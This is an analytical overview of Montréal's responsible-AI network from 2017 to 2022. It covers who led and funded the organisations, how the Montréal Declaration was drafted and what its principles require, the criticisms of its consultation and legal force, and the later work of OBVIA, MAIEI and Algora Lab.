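# Montreal's responsible-AI and AI ethics scene, 2017 to 2022

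## Who made up Montreal's responsible-AI network, and who paid for it?

Between 2017 and 2022, a loose group of universities, public bodies and non-profits in the Canadian province of Québec tried to set ethical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them worked in Montréal, already a leading centre for deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Their best-known product is the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ten ethical principles published on 4 December 2018. The group had no head office or common budget, but a handful of people were involved in several of the organisations at once, and most of the group's known funding came from the same few public funders.

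These organisations called their work responsible AI, meaning the effort to make AI fair, accountable, private, inclusive and open to democratic control. The field deals mainly with systems in use or close to use, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps doctors diagnose patients.

Existential-risk safety is research and advocacy to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It typically focuses on a future system that is more capable than the people supervising it and pursues goals they did not intend.

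### The organisations

The Declaration team came first. Université de Montréal launched the team's work on 3 November 2017, around a public forum on the socially responsible development of AI. The university's partner was the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the province's public research funding agencies. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a political philosopher at the university, started the project and chaired its scientific committee, which drafted the text with input from public workshops.

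Mila, the Québec AI institute, is a deep-learning research centre and the only one of the six bodies whose main work is technical. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist at Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Mila began as a university laboratory and became a separate non-profit in 2017. It runs an ethics programme called AI for Humanity, whose director, Myriam Côté, signed the Declaration on Mila's behalf. Her entry in the register of signatories, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, lists Mila's four missions in this order: research, training, technology transfer and AI for Humanity.

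OBVIA, the Québec observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology, is a research network led by Université Laval in Québec City. The university announced it on 3 December 2018, under the earlier acronym OIISIAN, in *L'Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2018). The network had about 160 researchers, and its scientific director was Lyse Langlois, a professor of industrial relations who headed an institute of applied ethics.

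Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) in 2018 as an independent non-profit. Gupta wrote in MAIEI's *Call for AI Ethics Fellows to Better Understand the Societal Impacts* (2018) that the institute aimed to help "define humanity's place in a world increasingly characterized and driven by algorithms".

Dilhac founded Algora Lab at Université de Montréal in 2019, to study AI ethics and to organise public deliberation about AI policy.

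CEIMIA, the Montréal centre of expertise, opened in June 2020 under the English acronym ICEMAI. It supports the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that Canada and France started. According to Cartt.ca's *Canada joins global AI partnership, opens research centre in Montreal*, the centre took on responsible AI and data governance, two of GPAI's four themes, and a sister centre in Paris took the other two. Bengio co-chaired the working group on responsible AI.

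The main dates are these:

- 3 November 2017: Université de Montréal and the FRQ launch the drafting of the Declaration.
- May 2018: Québec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, and the FRQ invite universities to propose an observatory on AI's effects on society.
- 3 December 2018: Université Laval announces OBVIA, the winning proposal.
- 4 December 2018: Université de Montréal, again with the FRQ, unveils the finished Declaration, as Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records.
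- June 2020: GPAI begins work, and the Canadian and Québec governments open its Montréal centre on the same day.
- End of 2022: all six organisations exist. OBVIA's first five-year grant has about a year to run. A federal working group that Dilhac co-chairs has written up its survey and public workshops in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and the co-chairs' foreword already mentions ChatGPT.

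### The same people in several places

The team's own report, *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence* (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018), credits eighteen people with drafting the Declaration. Bengio is one of them, as is Langlois, whose appointment at OBVIA became public the day before the Declaration did. Joëlle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, also headed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal at the time. Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at Université Laval, chaired the province's commission on ethics in science and technology. Three of the eighteen, including Bengio, held posts at IVADO, a data-science institute that Université de Montréal had set up with two affiliated schools, using $93 million of federal money.

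Only four of the eighteen committee members were professors of computer science, and most of the others came from philosophy, law, health, design and the social sciences, so this was not an industry committee. But two of the four, Pineau and Bengio, had a direct stake in companies that the principles would cover. The credits list Pineau's post at Facebook. For Bengio, they list his university chair and his posts at Mila and IVADO, but not Element AI, the Montréal company he had co-founded in October 2016.

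Dilhac's later posts linked the network even more closely. *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, a profile by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), lists a research chair at Mila, a role co-directing OBVIA's work on deliberation, and a seat on the federal government's Advisory Council on AI. CIFAR, a largely federally funded non-profit that runs Canada's national AI research strategy, pays for the chair. In spring 2021, Dilhac co-chaired the council's public awareness group and directed Algora Lab. The group held 19 online workshops that spring in partnership with the lab and CIFAR.

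Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, and it probably helped, because a philosopher who had run one public consultation knew how to run the next. But it also meant that few people in the network could judge its work independently.

### What the ethics bodies received

For the three organisations with published sums, nearly all of the money on record came from taxpayers.

| Organisation | Amount announced | Payer | Term |
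|---|---|---|---|
| OBVIA | $7.5 million | FRQ | five years from 2018 |
| GPAI's Montréal centre | up to $10 million | federal government | five years |
| GPAI's Montréal centre | $5 million | Québec government | announced in March 2018 |
| Mila | $100 million | Québec government | five years from 2017 |
| Mila | $44 million | federal government, through CIFAR | announced in 2017 |

The federal government promised up to $10 million, which had to cover GPAI's own activities as well as the centre's (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne presents Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence priorities for 2021*, 2021). A federal grants register shows $8,818,000 going to Montréal International, a non-profit, between July 2020 and March 2025 to establish "a new international non-governmental organization working in the field of artificial intelligence". The entry does not name CEIMIA, but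 the dates and description fit it, and this is very likely most of the promised $10 million.

The Declaration had no comparable major grant. The FRQ was its partner, and Université de Montréal's research office supplied staff to coordinate and edit the work.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) appears from its own statements not to have drawn on this public money. The 2025 version of its *About* page lists its income as donations, paid newsletter subscriptions, corporate sponsorship and sponsored content, and a donation appeal by the institute adds that gifts help pay for staff and software. *Our Contributions Policy* (2020) gives funders no say over programmes or publications. Under the policy, the institute generally names anyone who gives $10,000 or more, unless the donor asks to stay anonymous. Because donors can stay anonymous and MAIEI does not appear to have published accounts,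 outsiders cannot tell who its large donors were or whether it had any.

Algora Lab seems not to have published financial accounts either, which is common for a group inside a university. The clearest support on record is Dilhac's CIFAR chair, which ran from 2019 to 2024, according to Mila. The lab also took on commissions. *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau et al., 2021) reports that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, entrusted the lab with a public deliberation on AI ethics in 2020. It is unclear what UNESCO paid, if anything.

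### The $960 million around them

For comparison, Maxime Colleret and Yves Gingras (2020) used budgets and press releases to add up the public money announced for AI itself in Québec since 2016. Their total, published in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, is $960.3 million, which they call a minimum. It is the fullest count. Both study the history and sociology of science at Université du Québec à Montréal, and they write as open critics of the AI boom.

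More than half of it, $563.5 million, went to four linked organisations. Scale AI, a consortium of companies and universities that promotes AI in supply chains, received $290 million. Mila received $144 million, and IVADO and its industrial offshoot, IVADO Labs, received $129.5 million between them. The rest included $137 million for Element AI and several general budget lines, such as $65 million to help companies adopt AI.

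Mila's share may be somewhat too high. Colleret and Gingras credit the institute with the whole $100 million that Québec announced in 2017. But they also describe it as money for AI development in Montréal generally, and they quote the government's advisory committee as recommending $80 million for Mila. If Mila received $80 million, its total would be $124 million.

Mila's accounts for the year to 31 March 2019 list about $14.5 million from the Québec and federal governments, $194,000 in industry sponsorship, and $264,000 in research contracts, some of which may also have been public money. Even if every contract came from a company, private money equalled only about 3% of the public money. That is strikingly little for an institute that presented itself as a meeting place for research and industry. But the accounts cover a single early year, and companies also supported Mila's researchers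 in ways the accounts may not capture. Of the 20 Mila researchers who received CIFAR chairs in 2018 and 2019, nine also had a position with a company, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Samsung and Element AI.

Mila filed its accounts, but at the time of the study IVADO Labs and Scale AI had filed no financial reports with the federal corporate registry. When Colleret and Gingras asked Québec's economy ministry for the reports, the ministry confirmed that it had them but refused to release them, saying they contained strategic commercial information.

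Element AI, the odd item in the total, sold AI services to businesses and governments. Its public money was a $5 million federal loan, $33 million from the Québec government and $99 million from the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which manages the province's public pension savings. The last two sums date from September 2019, when, according to Colleret and Gingras, the company had no product on the market. About a month later it held a reception for politicians at Québec's National Assembly, with an ice-cream bar and a ping-pong tournament. Colleret and Gingras base their description of the evening on an OBVIA promotional brochure, and their study mentions the observatory nowhere else. In November 2020 the American software company ServiceNow bought Element AI for far less than its valuation a year earlier. The journalist Hemmadi's *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows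 to small group* (2021) reports that the governments got their money back.

OBVIA and the GPAI centre together received promises of $22.5 million. That equals about 2.3% of $960.3 million. The comparison is rough, for several reasons:

- The total includes loans and investments in Element AI, which are a different thing from grants. Without the company the figure rises to 2.7%.
- Colleret and Gingras left both OBVIA and the GPAI centre out of their total, so 2.3% is a ratio between two separate sums. Adding the two bodies to the total barely changes it.
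- The periods differ. The announcements in the total run from 2016 to 2019, with terms of one to seven years, while the federal grant that probably paid for the GPAI centre runs to 2025.
- The total leaves out tax credits worth 14 to 30% of what companies spent on certain kinds of AI research, and those would push the percentage down.
- Some ethics work sits inside the large sums. Mila's money helped to support AI for Humanity, and the FRQ and IVADO created three chairs on diversity and equity in data science, at $500,000 each.

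None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap. OBVIA's grant works out at $1.5 million a year for a network of some 160 researchers, and Mila took in almost ten times as much public money in the one year for which Colleret and Gingras had its accounts. (Private philanthropy, including grants to Mila from the American funder Open Philanthropy, is outside all of these figures.)

### Who advised and who received

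Colleret and Gingras also mapped the links between the 88 people who in September 2019 sat on the boards of Mila, IVADO Labs, Scale AI and a start-up programme called the Creative Destruction Lab, on the Québec and federal advisory committees for AI, or on the governing branches of CIFAR. They counted two people as linked if they served on the same body. Bengio had links to 77 of the others. Hélène Desmarais, a businesswoman who chaired or co-chaired four of the relevant boards, and Martha Crago, McGill's vice-principal for research, came next with 43 each.

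These links measure shared seats, which are weak evidence of influence because one seat on a large board links a person to everyone else on it. Bengio's 77 links show how widely he was involved, but the authors' further conclusion that he was the most influential person in Québec AI needs other evidence.

In May 2017 the Québec government set up a steering committee, known by its French acronym COGIA, to advise it on AI strategy. The co-chairs were Guy Breton, rector of Université de Montréal, which was a founding member of Mila, and Pierre Boivin, head of the investment company Claridge, who became chairman of Mila's board two months later. Six of the seventeen members and observers whom Colleret and Gingras list had positions at Mila. In 2018 the committee recommended giving Mila $80 million and continuing support for IVADO and Scale AI, whose managers also had seats on the committee. Colleret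 and Gingras say nobody broke the law, since Canada's conflict-of-interest act covers only public officials. They object to the appearance of a conflict, and to the government taking advice on how much to spend from the people who would manage the spending.

That complaint is persuasive, and it does not depend on their wider argument that AI would follow nanotechnology through hype into disappointment, a forecast that has held up poorly. Who sat on the committee and how much money was involved are the same whether or not the technology worked. A defender of the committee could fairly reply that in 2017 almost everyone in Québec who understood deep learning was already attached to Mila or one of its partners. That explains why such people were on the committee, but it is a weaker reason for having the chairman of Mila's board co-chair it.

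The map covers research funding and includes neither the Declaration's committee nor OBVIA. Bengio is the link between research funding and responsible-AI work. He helped write the principles, advised both governments, and led or helped govern organisations that, by Colleret and Gingras's estimate, would control more than $550 million of public funds.

### The federal picture, and the replies

Ana Brandusescu, a McGill researcher whose post was funded by the McConnell Foundation, came to a similar conclusion from federal data. For *Politique et financement de l'intelligence artificielle au Canada* (2021), she combined public records with 53 interviews, including one with MAIEI's Abhishek Gupta. She searched the federal database of grants and contributions from September 2007 to June 2020 for terms such as "machine learning" and found about $1.1 billion. By her classification, 71.7% went to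 for-profit organisations, 15.7% to non-profits and charities, and 12.6% to universities. Recipients in Québec received just over two-fifths of the total.

Brandusescu's figure of 71.7% for the for-profit share depends heavily on how she classified one consortium, Scale AI. It is the largest single recipient in her data, with $229.8 million, yet her total for all non-profits is only $174 million, so she seems to have counted it as a business. Colleret and Gingras treat it as a non-profit, and reclassifying it that way would lower the for-profit share to about 51%. Her broader point still holds, since Scale AI exists to fund AI projects in companies.

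She also puts publicly announced government investment for Québec at $1.2 billion, a quarter more than Colleret and Gingras found. The gap between two careful counts suggests how hard this money is to trace. The $22.5 million for OBVIA and the GPAI centre is 1.9% of her figure.

Brandusescu wanted companies and projects with large public grants to publish annual reports or quarterly budgets, with protection for trade secrets. She argued that this was needed because Canada had almost no regulation of AI in the private sector and relied on firms' own ethics frameworks. Hemmadi put her findings to the funders. Elissa Strome, who ran the national AI strategy at CIFAR, responded to the criticism about concentration by saying that Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton already had the researchers, companies and local government support. She added that some of the chairs were based elsewhere and that CIFAR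 had a programme on AI and society. The federal innovation department did not directly say whether its grants to AI companies carried any ethical requirements. Its spokesperson, Riyadh Nazerally, said that AI growth should reflect Canadian values, and cited the advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired, and Canada's part in GPAI as examples of the department's efforts.

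## How was the Montréal Declaration made, and what does it ask for?

Drafting began at a forum in Montréal's convention centre on 2 and 3 November 2017. About 400 researchers, academics and government officials discussed cybersecurity, legal liability, cultural bias and jobs, according to *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI* (Travers, 2017). At the end of the forum, Université de Montréal released a preliminary text built on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Thirteen months later, the seven values had become ten principles with some 60 clauses. The drafting team attributed this expansion to what it called co-construction, workshops in which citizens, experts and interest groups helped shape the text.

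### The consultation

The team opened the draft to online comments in November 2017 and held its first workshop in February 2018, with about thirty students at a winter school. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists fourteen sessions between then and late April: eight cafés in public libraries, five workshops (two of them in an undergraduate course on ethics and internal security), and a discussion at Haïti House in Montréal. The team published the results on 14 June. In the autumn it met a coalition of arts organisations, some 50 union officials and employees, and participants at the Canadian embassy's cultural centre in Paris. It also ran online surveys and took written proposals.

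The Montréal Declaration website lists some 15 deliberative workshops with over 500 participants. Dilhac used a different count in his testimony to Canada's Parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, citing more than 20 public events over eight months. The 500 participants include experts and interest groups, so the number of ordinary citizens was lower, and some of those were students taking part in class. Their views therefore can't be taken as a measure of Québec public opinion.

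Dilhac defended the consultation on other grounds. He told Parliament that everyone should have a chance to speak about AI because it affects everyone. He also argued that experts can clarify a dilemma but cannot settle it alone in a society with many different values. Finally, he said that the public has to trust AI before anyone can deploy it widely, and that people will not trust what they had no part in discussing.

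### Inside a workshop

Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design at Université de Montréal, ran the workshops. Participants read introductory documents at home. At the workshop, they heard a briefing, and facilitators then gave them short scenarios about life with AI in the near future, written to raise issues the 2017 forum had identified. The groups discussed what was at stake in each scenario and could reinterpret the draft principles in response. The drafting team then worked the groups' comments into the text.

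The harshest account of a session comes from an AI professor with no ties to Mila, interviewed anonymously for Senneville-Robert's (2021) master's thesis, *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires*. The professor attended one workshop and compared it to bar talk without the beer. He found the material close to science fiction. When he asked why they were discussing things fifty years away, an organiser replied that doing things properly now meant thinking about the risks fifty years ahead. He would rather have discussed data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information. He also thought the questions invited only one answer, since people asked whether robots should kill will of course say no.

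That last complaint is a good one. Organizers learn little by asking a question on which everyone already agrees, and the final text does contain a clause on killing. But this is one person's memory of one session, and it doesn't fit well with Dilhac's description of scenarios about the near future. Sessions may well have differed. A union meeting about changes to work, for instance, dealt with an immediate issue.

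### Gupta's working sessions

Abhishek Gupta's discussion group, from which MAIEI grew, ran its own review of the draft. Dilhac recalled that Gupta "organized seven meetings in no time", one for each principle, and that MAIEI then wrote a "substantive report" (quoted in Akif, 2019, *Exploring the ethical implications of AI*, a profile of Gupta in McGill's alumni magazine).

The group's own Meetup notices suggest there were fewer meetings. The notice for the third session, *AI Ethics*, lists both knowledge and democracy as topics. Another lists responsibility as the topic of the final working session, and one more announces an evening for pulling together "the previous 4 sessions". If the first two sessions also covered two values each, four sessions would have covered all seven, and the final evening would bring the total to five. Dilhac probably remembered the number of principles instead.

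Members read the relevant part of the draft before each evening meeting, where they split into groups for 50 minutes and then spent half an hour presenting their comments to each other. At a session to combine their comments, they went through the whole document. They planned to send in a single submission, and to publish it separately if they wanted significant changes. The meetings probably came before the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), which opened in May 2018 according to its *In Memoriam* (2024). MAIEI later signed the Declaration. Dilhac said the group had "no doubt contributed to its success", but he did not name a clause that it changed.

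### From seven values to ten principles

Five of the draft values survived more or less intact. The rest of the matching below rests on a comparison of the wording.

| Draft value, November 2017 | Principle, December 2018 |
|---|---|
| Well-being | Well-being |
| Autonomy | Respect for autonomy |
| Privacy | Protection of privacy and intimacy |
| Democracy | Democratic participation |
| Responsibility | Responsibility |
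| Justice | Equity |
| Knowledge | No principle of its own |
| None | Solidarity |
| None | Diversity inclusion |
| None | Prudence |
| None | Sustainable development |

The final Declaration dropped knowledge as a separate principle and moved its content to others. Digital literacy and critical thinking went to autonomy, open research to democratic participation, and access to knowledge to equity. Solidarity was one of the principles added, and Dilhac told Parliament that other documents did not contain it. Under this principle, AI should not replace people in work that depends on good relationships, and health services that use AI must take into account a patient's relationships with family and staff.

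Tracing any of these changes to a particular workshop is difficult. The Montréal Declaration website credits the process as a whole with having "enriched" the text. The McGill law professor Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, complains that the accessible record does not show exactly who took part, what information they received, or how far they could dissent. Bengio (2018) was more positive in *The Montréal Declaration*, describing "vast consensus" and claiming that "all forms of expertise were included".

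Raso thinks the consensus came partly from the choice of drafters. She notes that the team had no specialists in race, disability, media, or science and technology studies, fields whose scholars have long criticised technology. The published credits largely support this, but her description of the drafters as computer scientists, moral philosophers and lawyers omits the professors of public health, industrial relations, design and library science.

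### What the clauses require

Many clauses are so general that hardly anyone could object to them, such as the requirement that AI help people improve their health and living conditions. Others would change how companies and governments work if followed strictly.

Under the principle of democratic participation, the owners of an algorithm, including private companies, must let the relevant public authorities and stakeholders check its code. A vendor that treats its software as a trade secret would find this hard to accept. Public bodies that use algorithms to make decisions must let everyone see the code, unless misuse of the algorithm could cause serious danger.

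The same principle covers decisions that affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation. The people affected should get a justification in language they understand, with the most important factors laid out, in the form "we would demand of a human making the same kind of decision". A lender would have to cite factors such as income or missed payments, as a loan officer would, rather than just a score. The system must also be intelligible to its creators. That rule is very demanding for deep learning, because training, not a programmer, sets the millions of numbers that determine what a neural network does. Read strictly, it would keep much of the technology Mila works on out of such decisions.

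A human being must make the final decision in these cases, but only "where time and circumstance permit". Emergency braking in a car needs such an exception. An overworked benefits office could also claim it, and the text includes no test for distinguishing the two. The clause on killing has no exception, so a human must always make that decision. Bengio wrote that autonomous weapons had concerned him from the beginning.

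The principle of prudence supports restricting public access to an algorithm when its misuse would endanger public health or safety and is highly probable. Both conditions have to hold, so the clause as written doesn't cover misuse that is unlikely but catastrophic. It covers misuse by people, not systems that escape human control. It is also in tension with another clause, under which AI research should stay open to all.

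Some of the Declaration's least-known clauses are the most awkward for large technology companies. The Declaration says that online services may not require people to give up control of their personal data in exchange for access. It also says that users' online activity should count as labour that creates value, and that each type of service needs a variety of AI suppliers to prevent monopolies. Pineau of Facebook was among the drafters, but a company like Facebook would not have written these rules for itself. The Declaration is voluntary, so Facebook was not obliged to follow them.

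Under the Declaration, only humans can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations, but if a reliable system harms someone when used properly, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on its developers or users. Oddly, nobody would then be accountable for some injuries, and no clause settles who should compensate the victims.

The principles have no order of priority. Dilhac gave Parliament the example of medical data, where privacy may count for less than usual if using the data improves patients' health (well-being) and each patient consents (autonomy). This is sensible as ethics, but it leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever weighs the principles.

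The principles came with policy recommendations. Dilhac counted 35, and the university's launch release, *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018), groups them under eight headings. They include an independent organisation for public scrutiny of AI, a policy for auditing and certifying systems, and a strategy against political manipulation online.

### Raso's two divisions

Raso mainly objects to how the Declaration separates humans from machines. The preamble presents AI as autonomous systems that do what only "natural intelligence" was once thought able to do. She argues that, in practice, officials, databases, software and institutions together produce a government decision, so it makes little sense to ask whether the machine or the human made it. She concedes that the Declaration partly recognises this, since its clauses on public deliberation involve many people besides the developer.

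This is a weakness in the rule about final decisions. Suppose software ranks a thousand benefit claims by suspected fraud, and an official with two minutes for each file approves the ranking. A human has made the final decision. Under the clause, that decision should also be "free and informed", but the clause doesn't specify how much time, training or authority the official needs. Raso would rather assign duties at particular points in the system, such as when an agency builds a database or trains its front-line staff.

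She also objects that the Declaration treats harm as something yet to happen. The title refers to the "development" of AI, and the clauses set conditions for future systems. Meanwhile, police forces, border agencies and welfare offices were already using algorithms that harmed people. Raso suspects that the workshops' future scenarios encouraged this focus, a concern close to the anonymous professor's complaint.

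She is right that the text bans no existing technology by name, not even facial recognition. But she also writes that the drafters "seem unaware" of how algorithms divide and punish groups of people, which is unfair to Bengio, at least. In the week of the launch, he explained that a system trained on biased behaviour will repeat the bias. He described how predictive policing can reinforce itself when more officers go to an area, they report more crime, and the statistics are then used to justify sending even more officers. He wanted governments to force companies to use methods that reduce discrimination. The equity principle also covers systems that "reinforce, or reproduce" discrimination, which presupposes that discrimination already exists.

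Raso's reading of the phrase "sentient beings" is the least convincing part of the article. She connects it to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and longtermism, a view about the moral weight of the far future, and associates leading figures in both with eugenics. She concludes that hierarchies of race and gender "appear perfectly acceptable" under the Declaration. Yet its first clause on equity forbids AI that creates or reproduces discrimination based on sexual or ethnic differences, among others. Moral philosophers commonly write "sentient beings" to include animals, which is the more likely meaning here.

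### No legal force, and who signed

The Declaration is voluntary, and signing it is a public promise. It creates no offence, regulator or right to complain. Raso writes that it has no "teeth", unlike the codes of engineers and lawyers, which are just as broad but are backed by licences, complaints procedures and penalties. Joëlle Gélinas, a researcher at the Québec think tank IRIS whom Senneville-Robert quotes, made the same point in 2019 when she called the Declaration closer to observation than to regulation.

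Dilhac told Parliament that the Montréal Declaration was not binding and likened it to the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's ethical code for research on human subjects. He saw the text as a basis for legislation, and said his group's next task was to turn its principles into industrial standards and into human rights for a digital society. He also wanted companies to stop trying to write the ethical principles, or the laws that Parliament should write. The Helsinki comparison is a little generous, because ethics boards and medical journals make researchers follow that code, and no comparable bodies enforced the Montréal text.

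Catherine Régis, a law professor who helped draft the Declaration, defended its generality in Innovating Canada's *How Ethical Frameworks Can Unleash the Full Power of AI*, a sponsored feature from about 2022. She argued that general principles can guide an organisation's thinking without tying it to rigid rules, and that awareness is "a necessary first step". She added that binding norms with possible sanctions had to follow, and Raso agrees. It is unclear whether that first step brought binding norms any closer. The federal government proposed an AI law in 2022, but it was still a draft when Raso wrote two years later.

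*Montreal Declaration for responsible AI*, an undated slide by the Université de Montréal innovation group Inven-T, reports that 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed. The Déclaration de Montréal's online list, *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*, later reached 306 organisations, including small Canadian and French companies, a Moroccan school of information science, and Québec's professional order of human resources advisers. The Innovating Canada feature reports that many signatories wrote their own tools from the principles and that demand for practical help was strong. OBVIA's researchers produced a practical guide.

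Senneville-Robert's anonymous professor said he knew of companies that refused to sign because their lawyers could not reconcile the Declaration with any legal framework. His account is second-hand, and he named no company. If it is true, it weakens his own description of the Declaration as hollow, because lawyers rarely object to a promise that requires nothing of their client.

### Why Montréal embraced ethics

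In a thesis based on twelve interviews and a press review in Montréal and Toronto, Senneville-Robert argues that the consultation behind the Declaration gave AI researchers democratic legitimacy. The organisers chose the themes, and the participants knew too little about AI to move far from them. The organisers could then present the result as the voice of citizens. This let Bengio and his colleagues, who already had scientific authority, speak for the public in debates well outside computer science. According to Senneville-Robert, this helped them justify new arrangements between universities and companies, such as Mila's industrial partnerships.

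Some of this is well supported. COGIA, the committee advising Québec on AI strategy, recommended in May 2018 that the province build up expertise in responsible AI, partly because it would make the region more competitive. Dilhac's view that public trust is necessary for deploying AI is further support. Senneville-Robert thinks it safest to assume that the organisers sincerely wanted ethical AI and that their city also profited from the reputation.

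Other parts are weaker. The claim that participants could only ratify what the organisers already believed relies heavily on the professor who went to one workshop, and it is hard to reconcile with the four new principles the text gained. The chapter on the Declaration also doesn't identify a negotiation in which anyone used it to win approval for a partnership with industry. Senneville-Robert also writes that the text totally ignores political economy, but it has clauses on monopolies, users' labour and working conditions. The narrower complaint that nothing in the Declaration ensures a fair return for the taxpayers who financed Québec's AI industry holds up better.

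The comparison with Toronto is the most original part of the thesis. The two cities had similar pools of AI researchers and similar numbers of foreign corporate laboratories. But Toronto's economy was almost twice as large, and in 2018 it had 210 AI start-ups to Montréal's 120. Companies there competed harder for researchers and drew them towards business. Senneville-Robert argues that Montréal's academics had fewer offers from companies, which left room for university leaders to lead the discussion of AI ethics. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs ran the big public consultation of the period, as part of its plan to build a high-tech district on the waterfront.

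Bengio's strong convictions and his seat on almost every relevant body also mattered. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, his counterpart in Toronto, had worked part-time for Google since 2013 and was, according to their colleague Yann LeCun, less "of an organizer". Senneville-Robert also sees a strategic motive, since places that cannot match the spending of the United States or China can compete on ethics instead, as France and Britain also tried to do.

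The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that business erodes a research community's values comes largely from a Mila professor who was praising his own side. The comparison also covers only two cities, each with one dominant scientist, so it can't separate the effect of Montréal's smaller market from Bengio's influence. Senneville-Robert thinks both were necessary.

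## What did the organisations do with their mandates?

Dilhac had told Parliament that the next task was to turn the Declaration's principles into standards for industry. In 2021, researchers at OBVIA, the observatory led by Université Laval, took the more modest step of writing a questionnaire.

### OBVIA and its questionnaire

OBVIA's first director, Lyse Langlois, told ULaval nouvelles, the university's news site, that the Declaration would guide the network's research. Early topics included the protection of personal data and the automation of jobs. Langlois noted that several studies predicted massive job losses, but she expected from past experience that new work would appear too. The network also wanted to help the public judge digital technology for themselves and help officials write better policy.

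*Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021) contains a questionnaire for teams that design or run artificial intelligence systems (AIS). The guide was commissioned by an unnamed organisation, whose employees commented on the drafts. The questionnaire has 41 questions, with three to seven for each principle. Teams answer each question on a scale from "a lot" to "no", explain their answers, and note what would improve matters.

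Take a hypothetical company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Its developers might answer some of the questions like this:

| Principle | Question, shortened | A plausible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Could the system lead to discrimination? | A lot, if past managers favoured men and the software learned from their choices |
| Diversity inclusion | Did you use data representative of society from the start? | Very little, since the data mostly describe people the employer hired |
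| Democratic participation | Can designers and users understand how it works? | Somewhat, since recruiters see a score but few reasons |
| Responsibility | Do humans make or validate the final decisions? | Somewhat, since recruiters rarely open the files at the bottom of the list |
| Privacy | Can clients or users change or delete their data without your help? | No |

This exercise is useful because writing down the answers can reveal a real problem, such as nobody reading the lowest-ranked files. The team then has to propose a remedy in the next box on the form.

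But the questions are less strict than the Declaration in places. The Declaration requires a human to make the final decision in cases like this one, but the guide only requires a human to validate the software's recommendation. Seventeen of the 41 questions also concern "your clients or users". For hiring software, the client is the employer and the user is a recruiter, so the applicant, who has the most to lose, is arguably neither. A hurried team could therefore answer most of the privacy section truthfully without thinking about applicants, though a careful team would include them.

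The guide has no pass mark, and the answers don't add up to a score, because "a lot" is a good answer to some questions and a bad one to others. A team could do badly throughout and still launch its product. That is reasonable for a tool meant to start discussions, but the guide is far from an industrial standard. Marchildon and colleagues don't describe any team that has completed it, so its effect is unknown.

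The FRQ was satisfied enough with Obvia to double its funding, to $15 million for 2023 to 2028. The money was for research teams, support for young researchers, digital literacy and public debate. Under the original plan, Université Laval would run the network for five years and then alternate with its partners, but Obvia still describes itself as led by Laval, now with 23 universities and colleges.

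### MAIEI's newsletter and reports

MAIEI wrote mainly for the public. It held discussion evenings in the format Gupta had used to review the Declaration, and added a newsletter, *The AI Ethics Brief*, and a series of long reports, *The State of AI Ethics*. It published six volumes of the reports between June 2020 and February 2022, five of them in the first thirteen months.

The first volume covered agency and responsibility, security, disinformation and jobs, among other subjects. The institute's website now sorts its articles under a wider set of headings, including privacy, human rights, climate, health, education, the military and the arts. MAIEI therefore took a very broad view of AI ethics, focused mostly on AI's current and near-term effects on people.

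The best available measure of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's reach is its newsletter's subscriber count, which was over 15,000 by December 2024, according to the institute's *Open Letter* (2024). That is far more people than the Declaration's workshops reached, but the count doesn't measure how subscribers used what they read.

Gupta died on 30 September 2024. His co-founder, Renjie Butalid, wrote in the letter that closing the institute had at first felt like the simplest option. He decided to continue, and hoped to build "a fully functioning institute with paid staff", which suggests that much of the earlier work had depended on volunteers and on Gupta himself. The institute published its seventh report in November 2025, almost four years after the sixth, and in 2026 it was looking for contributors to an eighth.

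### Algora Lab's public deliberations

Algora Lab reused the Declaration's method, in which small groups discuss scenarios about life with AI. Its first big project was for UNESCO, whose expert group had drafted a global recommendation on AI ethics. The lab and Mila ran the workshops between 15 July and 10 August 2020 (Algora Lab, *ODAI UNESCO*, 2020). Mila and the governments of Québec and Canada helped fund the project.

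The lab's team describes two formats in *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA*. In 37 workshops, 287 people worked in groups of eight to ten for nearly three hours, comparing parts of the draft with a scenario. They judged whether the draft dealt with the main ethical questions, was relevant and could be applied in practice. Another 324 people attended eleven shorter online events, which the team called "délibinaires", a cross between a deliberation and a webinar. The team concedes that the shorter format let people give opinions but left little room to change their minds or reach a joint decision. More than half of the 611 participants, who came from 54 countries, therefore took part in something closer to an ordinary consultation.

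They were also unusually well educated. About 73% had a university degree. Of those who answered a follow-up survey, 65% were between 18 and 34. The team replies that it was looking for arguments that people from different places could share, and did not need a representative sample of the world's population for that. This is partly fair, but the team could still miss a good argument if the people who would make it are absent.

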